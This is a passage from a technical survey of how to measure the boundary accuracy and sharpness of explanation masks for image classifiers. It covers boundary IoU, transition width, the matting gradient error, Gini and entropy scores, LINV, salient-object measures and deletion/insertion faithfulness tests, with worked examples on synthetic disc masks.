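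The usual score is boundary recall, the share of the reference contour that has a superpixel border nearby. *Superpixels* (2016), a benchmark of many superpixel algorithms, allows a gap of 0.25 percent of the image diagonal, rounded to a whole pixel, while *Evaluation Framework of Superpixel Methods with a Global Regularity Measure* (2019) gives 2 pixels as an example. The tolerance for the test image would be 1 pixel under the first rule, so a disc 2 pixels too large would have a recall of 0.

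Boundary recall does not penalize extra borders. A grid of squares 3 pixels wide has a border within a pixel of every point in the image, so its recall is perfect for any object. The benchmark found that recall rises with the number of superpixels, so it compares algorithms over a range from 200 to 5,200 superpixels. According to *A comprehensive review and new taxonomy on superpixel segmentation* (2024), better recall does not necessarily mean better segmentation. Among explanation masks, a gradient map that breaks into scattered specks when thresholded can gain recall in the same way as a fine grid. Recall is therefore reliable only alongside precision, and the F-measure combines the two.

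Undersegmentation error measures how far superpixels leak across the reference contour. In one version, each superpixel is assigned to the reference region it overlaps most, and the error is the share of all pixels that end up in the wrong region. Because an explanation mask divides the image into only two regions, the mask and everything else, this error equals 1 minus pixel accuracy for the test masks. The version preferred in *Superpixels* gives exactly twice that, so neither version adds information to the overlap scores.

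The original version is worse for this purpose because it counts the full area of every region that touches an object, so one misplaced pixel can greatly increase the error. If a mask matches the test disc except for one missing object pixel, the error rises from 0 to 2.7, because the background now touches the object and its entire area is counted. *SEEDS* (2013), which introduces a superpixel algorithm, criticises the original version on these grounds and finds that a plain rectangular grid scores better on it than two well-known algorithms.

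Explained variation, another score in the benchmark, needs no hand-drawn outline. It is the share of the image's colour variation that remains when every region is filled with its average colour. A mask whose edge follows a strong colour edge scores well, whether or not that edge belongs to the object. The benchmark paper recommends explained variation only as a complement to scores based on outlines.

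### Applying the measures to explanation masks

Segmentation networks usually output a binary mask with one region per object. Explanation masks often have neither property, and this affects boundary measures more than it affects IoU.

The evaluator has to fix the threshold first, since it determines where the edge is. In mask B, each change of 0.05 in the threshold moves the edge by 2 pixels. At d = 6, Boundary IoU is 1.00 at a threshold of 0.5, 0.50 at 0.45 or 0.55, and 0.20 at 0.4 or 0.6, where Mask IoU is still about 0.85. A blurred mask's boundary score therefore depends on the threshold as much as on the mask, and an evaluator should report it for several thresholds.

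Using the reference to choose the threshold hides the boundary errors that the score is meant to measure. *Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning* searches the 70th to 97th percentiles for each brain scan and picks the one that maximises Dice against the outlined tumour. The chosen percentiles ranged from the 71st to the 96th. On the test image, a cut at the 84th percentile would bring the edge of mask B to within a pixel of the object's. The same percentile would do this even if mask B were pushed outward by 20 pixels, which would put its edge 20 pixels off by the 0.5 convention. Kim and colleagues also use the reference, by keeping as many pixels of the blurred map as the object has. That procedure would give all three test masks perfect boundary scores.

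Fragments and holes add a lot of contour for their area. If a mask follows the test disc exactly but has 50 stray specks of 3 by 3 pixels in the background, its Mask IoU is 0.95 and its Boundary IoU is 0.80. The specks account for more than half of the mask's contour pixels, so the precision of the F-measure is at most about 0.44 at small tolerances, and contour distances depend mostly on where the specks are. A hole with a radius of 29 pixels in the centre of an otherwise exact mask lowers Boundary IoU to 0.60.

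An evaluator can remove specks below a certain size before measuring, but should apply the same rule to every method and also report the scores without it. Otherwise a noisy map gets credit for a clean edge that the filtering produced. If a cut leaves no pixels, the mask has no contour to measure. Reinke and colleagues mention ad hoc rules for this case, such as a penalty equal to the largest distance within the image. In a 224-pixel image that penalty is 317 pixels, so one empty mask in a hundred would add about 3 pixels to a method's average.

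Masks that cover only part of an object are harder to judge. A mask of half the test disc, cut straight down the middle, follows the object's edge exactly along its curved side. Its contour is on average 9.7 pixels from the object's, about the same as mask C's 9 pixels, and its Boundary IoU is 0.39. But about 61 percent of the half disc's contour lies exactly on the object's edge and the rest is up to 50 pixels away, whereas all of mask C's contour is 9 pixels away. The median distance from the mask's contour to the object's is therefore 0 for the half disc and 9 for mask C.

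The spread of the distances therefore helps to interpret a low boundary score. When many of the distances from the mask's contour are close to zero and the others are large, the mask probably follows the object's boundary in some places and cuts across the object in others, as a mask of only a dog's head does at the neck. Distances that cluster around a middle value suggest that the mask's edge is in the wrong place. An evaluator should look at the distances from the mask to the reference separately, because the distances from the reference to the mask mainly show which parts of the object are missing.

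### Thin objects

When an object is narrower than 2d, all of its pixels lie within d of its contour, so its band is the whole object. If the mask is equally thin, Boundary IoU is identical to Mask IoU. Cheng and colleagues intended this for small objects, to avoid penalising errors twice as hard, but it also means that Boundary IoU adds nothing to Mask IoU for cracks, wires or blood vessels.

Forest, Porta and colleagues (2023), in *From Classification to Segmentation with Explainable AI*, used attribution methods to outline cracks in masonry. They trained a classifier to tell cracked from undamaged patches of wall, each 256 by 256 pixels, and thresholded its saliency maps to produce masks. Optional clean-up steps merged nearby regions, deleted those smaller than 50 pixels and closed larger gaps. They left out Grad-CAM because its maps are too coarse for such thin structures. They scored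 the masks on 100 cracked test patches using precision, recall, F1 and IoU, along with errors in the number, area and maximum width of the cracks. They did not report a contour distance.

The best attribution method reached an F1 of 38 percent, with an IoU of 24 percent, while a segmentation network trained on outlines reached 84 percent and 72 percent. Forest and colleagues note that cracks typically cover about 1 percent of the image, so an error of a few pixels is large in percentage terms. The width errors they report suggest that the cracks are roughly 7 or 8 pixels across at their widest. A boundary band of 2 percent of the image diagonal, or 7 pixels, would therefore cover these cracks entirely.

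For an object this thin, a low IoU says little about the kind of error. A crack 8 pixels wide gets an IoU of about 0.24 from a centred mask 34 pixels wide, and nearly the same from a mask of the right width that is 5 pixels to one side. The average contour distance would separate these cases, at 13 pixels for the first and 4 for the second. Pang and Zhao shifted thin lines by 3 and by 6 pixels. IoU was 0 both times, while ASD was 2 and 5 pixels and HD95 was 3 and 6. (ASD understates the shift because each contour pixel is matched with the nearest edge of the line, which may be the wrong one.)

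The width error in the crack study comes closest to a boundary measure. It was 1.7 pixels for the network trained on outlines and 12 pixels for layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the classifier's score back through the network layer by layer. An adapted version of the Explainer of Stalder and colleagues had an error of about 30 pixels, or 13 millimetres of wall. The adapted Explainer found 74 to 81 percent of the crack pixels, but less than a fifth of the area it marked was crack.

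Forest and colleagues attribute the excess width to a training objective that doesn't penalise the mask's area strongly enough for thin shapes. They also suspect that blacking out parts of the image works badly when the cracks are dark. Their result shows that masks from this kind of training don't follow boundaries closely on every sort of image, but it doesn't directly test the original method because they changed the training objective and the network.

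In the same study, the researchers also drew artificial cracks on undamaged patches, widened each over five time steps, and checked whether the masks grew too. This test measures only change, so a constant overshoot doesn't affect the result. For layer-wise relevance propagation, the average correlation with time was 0.80 for measured width and 0.84 for measured area. The Explainer's masks tended to shrink as the cracks grew, with correlations of −0.48 and −0.81. The drawn cracks looked unlike those in the training data, which Forest and colleagues found generally lowered the quality of the explanations, so the classifier may be partly at fault.

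### How often attribution papers report a boundary measure

Papers on attribution methods rarely seem to report boundary measures, even when they make claims about edges. None of the four metrics that Stalder and colleagues used is a boundary measure, and the brain tumour study compares its heatmaps with the outlined tumours using only Dice and IoU. The extra work is unlikely to be the reason, because anyone who computes IoU on binarised masks already has the two masks that Boundary IoU and the contour distances require.

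A search for exceptions can turn up papers that use "saliency" in a different sense. *Learning from Noisy Prompts* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses saliency maps and reports HD95 and ASD for medical images, but the part of the network that produces the maps is trained on outlines drawn by experts, so the maps predict where an organ is and don't explain a classifier.

Their comparison does show that a distance measure can change a ranking. On scans of the last section of the small intestine, the segmentation network UNet++ had a better Dice score than nnUNet (51.8 against 46.6) and a slightly better IoU, but much worse HD95 (50.6 against 30.2) and ASD (17.9 against 11.6). Stray regions raise both distances, so these figures alone don't establish that nnUNet's edges were better.

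## Measuring how sharp the transition is

Binarising a mask removes its blur, so evaluators have to measure sharpness on the continuous values of the mask as its makers present it. A few simple measures do this well. The scores that attribution papers report for focus, sparsity or cleanness mostly measure other properties.

### The width of the transition

The most direct measure is the distance over which the mask falls from 0.9 to 0.1. Engineers describe the rise of an electrical signal in the same way, leaving out the first and last tenth because the ends of a gradual change are hard to locate. For an explanation mask, the procedure is:

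1. Trace the contour where the mask's value crosses 0.5.
2. At evenly spaced points on it, read the mask's values along a line perpendicular to the contour.
3. Find the nearest place inward where the value reaches 0.9 and the nearest place outward where it drops to 0.1.
4. Record the distance between the two, and report the median and the spread over all points.

Mask B has the value 0.9 at radius 34 and 0.1 at radius 66, so its width is 32 pixels all the way round. Masks A and C have a width of 0, though a program that interpolates between neighbouring pixels will report a little under 1 pixel. A quicker method counts the pixels with values between 0.1 and 0.9 and divides that count by the length of the 0.5 contour. For mask B this gives 10,053 / 314, which is also 32 pixels.

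Masks A and C are perfectly sharp but wrongly placed, so the transition width should be reported with a boundary score. Mask A has an average contour distance of 5 pixels and a transition width of 0, mask B has 0 and 32, and mask C has 9 and 0. Together, the two measures separate B from C, which soft IoU could not. The width also stays the same when the object is larger, unlike the gap between the best and the mean IoU over thresholds.

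The grid from which a saliency map is enlarged sets an expected minimum for the transition width. With bilinear enlargement, the steepest possible fall has a 10–90 width of about 26 pixels for a 7 by 7 grid and about 13 pixels for a 14 by 14 grid. If a Grad-CAM map has a much narrower transition than its grid allows, someone has probably stretched its contrast or thresholded it. Either step makes any map sharp, so papers should state whether they measured the width before or after such processing.

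If a mask is uneven, the procedure can record a wide transition where there is no blur. In the exact disc whose right half has the value 0.4, for example, part of the 0.5 contour runs down the middle, and the value doesn't drop to 0.1 until the disc's right edge, up to 50 pixels away. The median width is still 0 because the other 61 percent of the contour lies on the outer edge, but the mean would be misleading. The width is undefined for faint masks that never reach 0.9. For these, an evaluator can use 10 and 90 percent of the local drop instead, since leaving such points out would favour the faintest maps.

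### Undecided pixels

A simpler approach skips the contour and asks how many pixels the mask leaves undecided. The share of pixels between 0.1 and 0.9 is 20 percent for mask B and 0 for A and C. A version without cut-offs averages

4m(1 − m)

over all pixels, where m is the mask's value. The expression is 1 at m = 0.5 and 0 at m = 0 or 1, so any binary mask scores 0. Mask B scores 0.17.

Both numbers depend on the sizes of the image and the object. Cropping the test image to 140 by 140 pixels raises mask B's average from 0.17 to 0.43. Dividing the sum by the contour's length instead of by the number of pixels removes this dependence and gives 26.7 pixels, two thirds of the 40-pixel fade.

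This measure doesn't distinguish faintness from blur. An exact disc with the value 0.67 throughout has a perfectly abrupt edge, but it scores 0.14, almost as much as mask B. A score of 0 proves that a mask is binary, but the average doesn't depend on where the intermediate values are, so a high score could come from a soft edge, a pale interior or a grey haze over the background.

### The gradient error used in image matting

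Image matting is the task of cutting an object out of a photograph by estimating the opacity of every pixel, including partly transparent ones such as those in hair. The result, an alpha matte, has values from 0 to 1 like an explanation mask, and researchers in this field have long cared about soft edges. Rhemann, Rother and colleagues (2009), in *A Perceptually Motivated Online Benchmark for Image Matting*, proposed the gradient error:

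gradient error = Σ (∇m − ∇g)²

Here ∇m and ∇g are the gradients of the estimated and reference mattes, which measure how steeply the matte values change at each pixel. Both come from Gaussian derivative filters with a width setting of 1.4, which smooth each matte slightly before measuring its slope.

Rhemann and colleagues tested the formula against the judgments of 17 people, who ranked small image crops by how realistic the cut-out object looked on a plain background. On crops with oversmoothed or falsely abrupt edges, the gradient error's ranking had a correlation of 0.75 with the average viewer's, compared with 0.51 for the mean squared error and 0.45 for the sum of absolute differences. These figures somewhat overstate the gradient error's advantage, because the researchers picked cases where they expected the older measures to disagree with people, and tuned the filter width and the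 exponent on the same rankings.

The measure became standard in matting. *Bridging Composite and Real* (2020) reports it alongside pixelwise errors because it favours clear details. It can also rank methods differently from pixelwise errors. In the results that the survey *Deep Image Matting* (2023) collects from the matting benchmark, the method "Learning" has slightly lower absolute and squared errors than "Robust", but a higher gradient error (1.35 against 1.2).

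The size of the error depends on how a program scales its filters, so the values below are relative to the error of an empty mask. They apply to a fade centred on the edge of the test disc:

| Full width of the fade | 4 pixels | 10 pixels | 20 pixels | 40 pixels (mask B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient error (empty mask = 1) | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.87 |

The error responds to blur, most strongly among fairly crisp masks. But masks A and C score 2.0 and 1.8, worse than mask B and worse than an empty mask. A sharp edge in the wrong place adds error twice, at its own position and at the reference edge it missed. With this filter, any sharp edge more than about 2.3 pixels off scores worse than an empty mask. Matting researchers rarely meet this problem because a user usually marks the band in which the edge must lie, but explanation masks are seldom that close to the outline.

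An evaluator can avoid this by comparing each mask with its own binarised version instead of the human outline. Masks A and C then score 0 and mask B still scores 0.87, so the score reflects only blur. Some variants of the error don't work with binary outlines. *Fast Multi-Level Foreground Estimation* (2020) adapts the error to colours and sums it only over pixels where the reference matte is translucent. A binary outline has no such pixels, so every mask would score 0.

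### Why total variation doesn't register blur

Total variation adds up the steepness of the mask at every pixel, Σ|∇m|. Training objectives often penalize it to keep masks smooth, but it does not measure sharpness. It is 314 for both mask B and a sharp disc of radius 50.

Mask B and the sharp disc have the same total variation because total variation equals the length of a mask's contour averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Cutting mask B at different thresholds gives circles with radii spread evenly between 30 and 70. Their average radius is 50, so their average length is 2π × 50, or 314 pixels. The sharp disc gives a circle of radius 50 at every threshold, so its average length is also 314 pixels. A wider fade has a gentler slope over more pixels, and the two effects cancel in the sum.

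The total is higher for mask A (346) than for mask C (258) only because A's circle has a longer outline. Total variation does increase with ragged outlines and scattered specks, because both add contour.

Total variation becomes useful when divided by the sum of squared gradients. The ratio, Σ|∇m| / Σ|∇m|², gives a width in pixels because squaring gives steep slopes more weight. For mask B it is 314 / 7.85, or 40 pixels, the full width of the fade. For a sharp mask it is about 1 pixel. The ratio requires no threshold or traced contour, but it is sensitive to faint noise. If the values around a sharp disc fluctuated by 0.05 from pixel to pixel across the image, the result would rise from about 1 pixel to about 6.

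### Gini index, entropy and file size

Attribution papers more often report how concentrated a map is. The usual choice is the Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of income. Suwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Smaller is Better*, compute it by sorting the N pixel values from smallest to largest, v₁ to v_N:

Gini = 1 − 2 · Σ (vₖ / total) · (N − k + 0.5) / N

The index is 0 if all pixels have the same value and close to 1 if only one pixel is nonzero. For a binary mask, it equals 1 minus the share of the image the mask covers. Mask C therefore scores 0.90, better than the exact disc's 0.84, because it is smaller. Blur has a modest effect. Mask B scores 0.80, the same as a sharp disc of radius 56.

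Suwal and colleagues studied traffic sign classifiers and took a higher Gini index to mean that people can understand an explanation more easily. Han, Kim and Kwak (2024) use the index for the same purpose in *Respect the Model*, but their results show that it has little to do with edges. They computed maps with their own method at three resolutions and enlarged the coarser ones bilinearly. With ResNet-50, the map that started at 7 by 7 had a higher Gini index (0.682) than the one that started at 28 by 28 (0.628). With VGG-16, the order was reversed, with 0.437 for the 7 by 7 map and 0.629 for the 28 by 28 map.

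Small masks also score better on related metrics. Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, define sparsity as a map's largest value divided by its mean, which for a binary mask is 1 divided by the fraction of the image it covers. They suggest that high sparsity might make a map easier to understand, but leave that to be tested on users. The complexity score in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (2021) is also best when a map highlights few pixels.

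Entropy comes in two versions. The first treats each pixel's share of the total saliency, p, as a probability and computes −Σ p · ln p / ln N, which is low when few pixels hold most of the saliency. The second measures how varied the grey levels are, regardless of where they appear. The table also includes the exact disc for comparison.

| Score | Mask A | Mask B | Mask C | Exact disc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
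| Total variation, in pixels | 346 | 314 | 258 | 314 |
| Gini index | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Sparsity (largest value / mean) | 5.3 | 6.1 | 9.5 | 6.4 |
| Entropy of saliency shares | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Entropy of grey levels, in bits | 0.7 | 3.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Only the last row clearly separates mask B from the rest. A fade contains many grey levels, while a binary mask contains only two, so it can't score above 1 bit. But a mask of 0.5 everywhere has a single grey level and scores 0, as if it were perfectly crisp.

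Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, object more generally that the Gini index and both entropies ignore position, so randomly scrambling all the pixels of a map leaves these scores unchanged. The same is true of the share of undecided pixels. Compressed file size does depend on position, and some researchers take a small file as a sign of a simple map. But Myana and colleagues point out that a map with sharp object boundaries may compress worse than a blurred one without being any noisier. JPEG builds small blocks of the image from smooth waves, and an abrupt edge takes many more of these waves than a slow fade. Choosing maps by small file size could therefore favor blurred ones.

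Their measurements on six classifiers illustrate the problem with concentration as a measure of sharpness. One of the methods they compared, IDGI, weights each pixel by its squared gradient and puts most of its saliency into a few isolated bright points. It had the highest Gini index on five of the six classifiers and the lowest IoU with the object outlines on all six.

### Measuring noise with LINV

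Myana and colleagues propose two measures of their own, LINV-C and LINV-P, which estimate how much random fluctuation a map contains. LINV stands for log-inverse noise variance. For LINV-C, they slide a 3 by 3 filter over the map:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 1 |
| −2 | 4 | −2 |
| 1 | −2 | 1 |

The filter's output is 0 on flat areas and even slopes, and large where neighbouring values change erratically. The noise variance σ² is the sum of the squared outputs divided by 36(H − 2)(W − 2), where H and W are the map's height and width. The score is −log₁₀(σ²), so a higher score means a cleaner map. LINV-P cuts the map into patches, finds the patterns the patches share, and estimates the noise from the variation left over. The two methods gave similar results on every network.

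On our test masks, LINV-C is about 3 for A and C and about 7 for B, so the blurred mask scores as cleaner by four orders of magnitude in variance. A curved edge in a binary mask is a staircase of pixels, and the filter responds at every step. It doesn't respond to edges that run straight along a row or column, so a sharp square would score about 5, with only its four corners counting as noise. A high score is therefore not evidence of clean edges. Myana and colleagues present LINV as a measure of noise, not sharpness, and advise using it together with tests of faithfulness and localisation.

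Their own method, ERIG, had the highest LINV on all six networks they tested. With ResNet-101, it scored 16.8 on LINV-C, compared with 10.1 for SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, and 6.6 for the widely used integrated gradients. Across the networks, ERIG beat the next best method by between 6.7 and 10.5.

Some of that lead may come from the scale of the maps' values. Dividing every value in a map by 10 raises LINV by 2 without making the map cleaner. Myana and colleagues acknowledge that the measure does not correct for scale. A score of 16.8 corresponds to fluctuations of a few billionths, which suggests that the map's values are tiny.

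The same doubt affects their main evidence for LINV, which is its rank correlation of 0.91 to 0.93 with two measures of how much a map changes when the image changes slightly. Neither measure corrects for the map's scale. LINV's correlation with a third measure that does was only 0.52 to 0.55, and it fell to about 0.2 without ERIG. Rescaling all maps to run from 0 to 1 first would make the comparison more convincing. LINV's correlation with the concentration measures was at most 0.66, or 0.43 without ERIG, which supports the claim that concentration and noise are different.

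### Combined scores from salient object detection

In salient object detection, a neighbouring field, networks learn from human outlines to find the object that stands out in a picture. As with explanation masks, their output is a continuous map and the reference is binary. The survey *Salient Object Detection in the Deep Learning Era* (2019) lists the structure measure and the weighted F-measure as two scores that go beyond counting pixels when comparing such a map with its reference.

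The structure measure comes from Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *Structure-measure*. It is the average of two parts. The object-aware part reflects two properties of a good map, sharp contrast between foreground and background and uniform values within each. For the foreground, the formula is

O = 2x̄ / (x̄² + 1 + 2λs)

where x̄ is the mean of the mask's values inside the object, s is their standard deviation and λ is 0.5. The background gets the same formula with 1 − m in place of m, and the two results are averaged in proportion to their areas. The region-aware part cuts the image into four blocks that meet at the object's centre. In each block, it compares the mask with the reference by mean brightness, by contrast and by correlation.

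These formulas don't measure how quickly the mask changes at the edge, despite the words "sharp contrast". A fade and a missing patch both lower the mean inside the object and raise the spread. Shuffling the values within the object and within the background of each block would not change the score.

In the weighted F-measure, Margolin, Zelnik-Manor and Tal (2014), in *How to Evaluate Foreground Maps?*, responded directly to a problem with blur. They showed that average precision and a similar curve-based score could prefer a fuzzy map that captured much of the background over a cleaner one. Their alternative uses the continuous values without thresholds and treats errors differently depending on where they are. Inside the object, it averages each error with those nearby and keeps the smaller of the original and the average, so a scattering of missed pixels costs less than a solid gap. Outside,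 it multiplies each error by

2 − 0.5^(Δ/5)

where Δ is the distance to the object in pixels. The weight is about 1 next to the object, 1.5 at 5 pixels and close to 2 far away. Precision and recall then follow from the weighted errors, and the score is their harmonic mean.

| Score | Mask A | Mask B | Mask C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure measure | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| its object-aware part | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
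| its region-aware part | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Weighted F-measure | 0.88 | 0.76 | about 0.8 |

The structure measure ranks the blurred mask first. Its object-aware part, which is meant to capture contrast, ranks mask C first. The background fills 84 percent of the image, so mask C's clean background affects the score more than its missing rim.

Mask B has the lowest weighted F-measure because its fade extends 20 pixels into the background, where errors are weighted almost double. The penalty for a narrow fade is small. A mask with a 4-pixel fade centred on the object's edge scores 0.98, compared with 0.96 for a sharp disc that is 2 pixels too large. The weighted F-measure is the better of the two scores for anyone who wants a single number that takes blur into account, but it doesn't separate blur from misplacement.

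Both scores are routine in salient object detection. For example, *Salient Object Detection via Integrity Learning* (2021) reports them together. Attribution papers seem to have adopted neither. Myana and colleagues measure localisation with IoU, pixel accuracy and F1, and Han and colleagues use the pointing game and the share of attribution inside the object.

These measures are meant to tolerate small errors in the human outline. Margolin and colleagues held that a good measure should rank maps the same way when the outline is slightly inaccurate, and Fan and colleagues also tested for this by altering the outlines slightly. That tolerance makes sense for judging whether a detector has found the object, but it makes it harder to distinguish two masks whose edges differ by a few pixels.

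## Testing the mask on the classifier

Boundary scores and transition widths describe a mask's shape, so they can't show whether the classifier uses the marked pixels. Other tests alter the image according to the mask, run the classifier again and record how its confidence changes. Petsiuk and colleagues designed two such tests because, they argued, a score based on human judgement can't show whether an explanation gives the true cause of a decision.

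Whether a better edge would change such a score depends on what the classifier responds to, as two imaginary classifiers for the test disc illustrate. The proportional classifier's confidence equals the share of the disc that is visible. The threshold classifier has full confidence while at least half of the disc is visible and none otherwise. Neither responds to the background, and both count a pixel at half strength as half a pixel. Real classifiers may often be closer to the threshold classifier, since the head alone can be enough to recognise a cat.

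### Removing and adding pixels in order

Deletion works as follows:

1. Rank the pixels from most to least salient.
2. Black out the next group of pixels and run the classifier on the altered image.
3. Record its confidence in the original class, and repeat until the whole image is black.
4. Plot confidence against the share of the image removed, and compute the area under the curve.

Deletion removes pixels in the order the map ranks them. If the map ranks the important pixels first, the classifier's confidence drops early and the area under the confidence curve is small. Insertion starts from a blurred or blank image and restores pixels in the same order, so a large area is better.

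Both scores are rank-based, so sharpening a mask without reordering its pixels leaves them unchanged. Gomez and colleagues showed this with a saliency map of a bird. They rescaled its values until the highlighted area shrank from a broad patch to a small spot, and both scores stayed the same.

A binary mask has the opposite problem, because the program has to order the tied pixels within the kept part and within the removed part. The table gives the deletion scores of the test masks when the program breaks ties at random, along with the best and worst scores possible with other orders.

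| Deletion score (lower is better) | Mask A | Mask B | Mask C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional classifier, random ties | 0.095 | 0.078 | 0.216 |
| Proportional classifier, range over all orders | 0.078 to 0.111 | 0.078 | 0.078 to 0.355 |
| Threshold classifier, random ties | 0.095 | 0.078 | 0.078 |

Mask B gets the same score as an exact disc, and sharpening it or pushing it outward by 20 pixels wouldn't change that score. Mask A's surplus rim worsens its score by less than 0.02. Mask C's score depends heavily on when the program reaches the missing ring, which lies somewhere among 44,895 tied pixels. With the threshold classifier, the missing ring doesn't affect the score, because the classifier's confidence falls to zero long before the program reaches it.

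The step size limits the test further. On a 224 by 224 pixel image, the usual procedure changes 224 pixels at a time, so it gets through mask A's whole rim in about seven of its 224 steps. Gomez and colleagues describe a version that works on the map's own grid. With a 7 by 7 map, each step blacks out a square 32 pixels wide, so edge detail finer than that cannot affect the result.

Deletion and insertion can also favor different degrees of concentration in a map. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) introduces an attribution method that scores the cells of a grid laid over the image. As the grid became finer, deletion improved from 0.097 to 0.090, while insertion worsened from 0.402 to 0.340. According to the paper, maps score better on deletion when they single out a few decisive regions, and better on insertion when they spread out and so restore secondary evidence as well. The paper calls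 the first kind of map sharper, meaning more narrowly focused, which is unrelated to the width of the transition at an edge.

### What the classifier sees during the test

A half-blackened photograph is unlike the images the classifier was trained on, so the classifier's response to it may be a poor guide to how it handles normal images. Gomez and colleagues checked this on photographs of birds by comparing a ResNet-50 network's internal representations of altered and unaltered images. With 40 percent of the image blacked out, the representations were already far from those of normal photographs. Blurring changed them less, probably because a blurred image keeps its coarse structure.

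*Making Sense of Dependence* nevertheless prefers deletion to insertion because deletion starts from the real image. The two positions are compatible because the paper's insertion test starts from a black image instead of a blurred one.

In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues tested six faithfulness scores on nine real attribution methods and three dummy maps that ignore the classifier: random noise, a blob in the centre of the image, and the output of a Sobel filter, which marks edges anywhere in the photograph. None of the six scores ranked all three dummies poorly on every network and dataset. With ResNet-50, the deletion score gave random noise a good rank.

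The colour that replaces the removed pixels also matters. When Stassin and colleagues switched between black, white and two kinds of random values, deletion's rankings sometimes correlated below 0.2 with each other. A version that removes square patches was much more stable, with correlations above 0.85, but its patches were 14 pixels wide on ImageNet photographs, wider than the edge errors of masks A and C. Stassin and colleagues recommend repeating such tests with several replacement values.

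### Bringing the values back

Besides sparsity, which depends only on the map, Gomez and colleagues proposed deletion correlation and insertion correlation, which use both the map's values and the classifier. At each step of the deletion test, the evaluator records the saliency s of the area just removed and the drop v in the classifier's confidence. Deletion correlation is the linear correlation between s and v across all steps. Insertion correlation is the linear correlation between the saliency of each area restored and the resulting rise in confidence.

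A perfect score means that a pixel with twice the saliency has twice the effect, a property Gomez and colleagues call calibration. Calibration bears on sharpness because a mask with an abrupt edge implies that the evidence also ends abruptly.

Magnitude-aligned scoring, which Walker, Simon and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, introduced, keeps the insertion curve and subtracts a penalty. Two quantities enter at each step k:

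- the model response MR(k), which is the classifier's confidence so far, rescaled to run from 0 to 1;
- the density response DR(k), which is the share of the map's total saliency restored so far.

The penalty at that step is |MR(k) − DR(k)|. If 90 percent of the confidence returns with only half of the saliency, the other half lies on pixels that contribute little, and the penalty is large. The score is the area under MR minus the area under the penalty. A deletion version adds the penalty instead, since lower scores are better in deletion.

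Their example uses a photograph of a warplane and two saliency maps that look nearly identical, except that one is noisy. The noisy map scores higher on insertion, 0.992 to 0.975. Subtracting the penalties, 0.183 for the noisy map and 0.067 for the clean one, puts the clean map ahead, 0.908 to 0.809.

For the test masks and the proportional classifier, with ties broken at random, the scores are:

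| Score | Exact disc | Mask A | Mask B | Mask B after sharpening | Mask C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Deletion correlation | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Magnitude-aligned insertion | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.62 |

The sharpened mask is the one passed through the S-shaped curve. Sharpening changes both new scores but not insertion, though magnitude-aligned scoring changes by only 0.02 when a 40-pixel fade almost disappears. Deletion correlation changes more, and for this classifier it equals the ordinary correlation between the mask and the outline. If a classifier's reliance on the disc did fade towards the rim, a blurred mask would have the higher correlation. This is correct for a test of faithfulness, but it means that neither score measures sharpness itself.

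There is less reason to trust the correlations on real networks. In Gomez and colleagues' benchmark, deletion correlation ranged from 0.10 to 0.57, while insertion correlation stayed between −0.12 and 0.04, about what random values would give. RISE had the highest deletion correlation but an insertion correlation of −0.11. If a pixel's apparent effect depends so much on whether the test adds or removes it, the scores can hardly show whether the evidence ends at a particular boundary.

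### Good on insertion, poor on overlap

Myana and colleagues report both kinds of score for the same maps. On insertion, deletion and a related test, their method ERIG led the strongest competitor by an average of 0.44 percent across six networks. On three measures of overlap with object outlines, its average lead was about 28 percent. According to them, the first lead is smaller because those tests depend only on the order of the pixels.

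The small lead shouldn't suggest that all methods score alike on such tests. These are the results for ResNet-101, with IoU averaged over 19 thresholds:

| Method | Insertion | IoU with the outline |
|---|---|---|
| IDGI | 0.492 | 0.021 |
| ERIG | 0.489 | 0.162 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.395 | 0.078 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.381 | 0.045 |
| Blur integrated gradients | 0.310 | 0.064 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.183 | 0.129 |

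IDGI ranks first on insertion but last on IoU, while SmoothGrad ranks last on insertion and second on IoU. The two rankings of the six methods have a correlation of about −0.26, though six methods are too few to establish a trend. Neither insertion nor IoU measures edges. IDGI's isolated bright points can be the right pixels to restore first without forming a region that has an edge, so an insertion score can't replace a boundary score.

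### Average Drop

A simpler test multiplies the image by the mask once and runs the classifier on the result. Chattopadhay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, used this to compare their method with Grad-CAM. If Y is the confidence on the full image and O the confidence on the masked one, then

Average Drop = average over images of max(0, Y − O) / Y

usually in percent, with lower values better. When masking raises the confidence, the drop counts as 0, and a companion score records how often that happens. (Domeniconi and colleagues print O in the denominator. This is presumably a misprint, because the "drop" would then exceed 100 percent whenever confidence fell by more than half.)

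The score doesn't penalize a mask for keeping too much. Mask A has a drop of 0 with both imaginary classifiers, and so does a mask of 1 everywhere. *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* uses Fake-CAM, a deliberately meaningless map that keeps almost the whole image, to demonstrate this problem. Fake-CAM's Average Drop was 0.15 percent in one setting and 0.38 percent in another, compared with 26.13 and 8.61 percent for Score-CAM, the best real method.

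Results also don't carry over well between studies. On ImageNet, Chattopadhay and colleagues found a drop of 36.84 percent for Grad-CAM++ and 46.56 percent for Grad-CAM. A recent comparison in *DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse order, with drops of 15.3 percent for Grad-CAM and 19.7 percent for Grad-CAM++, averaged over three networks. Both results could be right, since the networks and images differ, but a ranking that changes with the network is weak evidence about the methods themselves.

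### Weighing size against confidence

Dabkowski and Gal's saliency score sets the size of the mask against the confidence it preserves. Stalder and colleagues adapted it to images with several classes:

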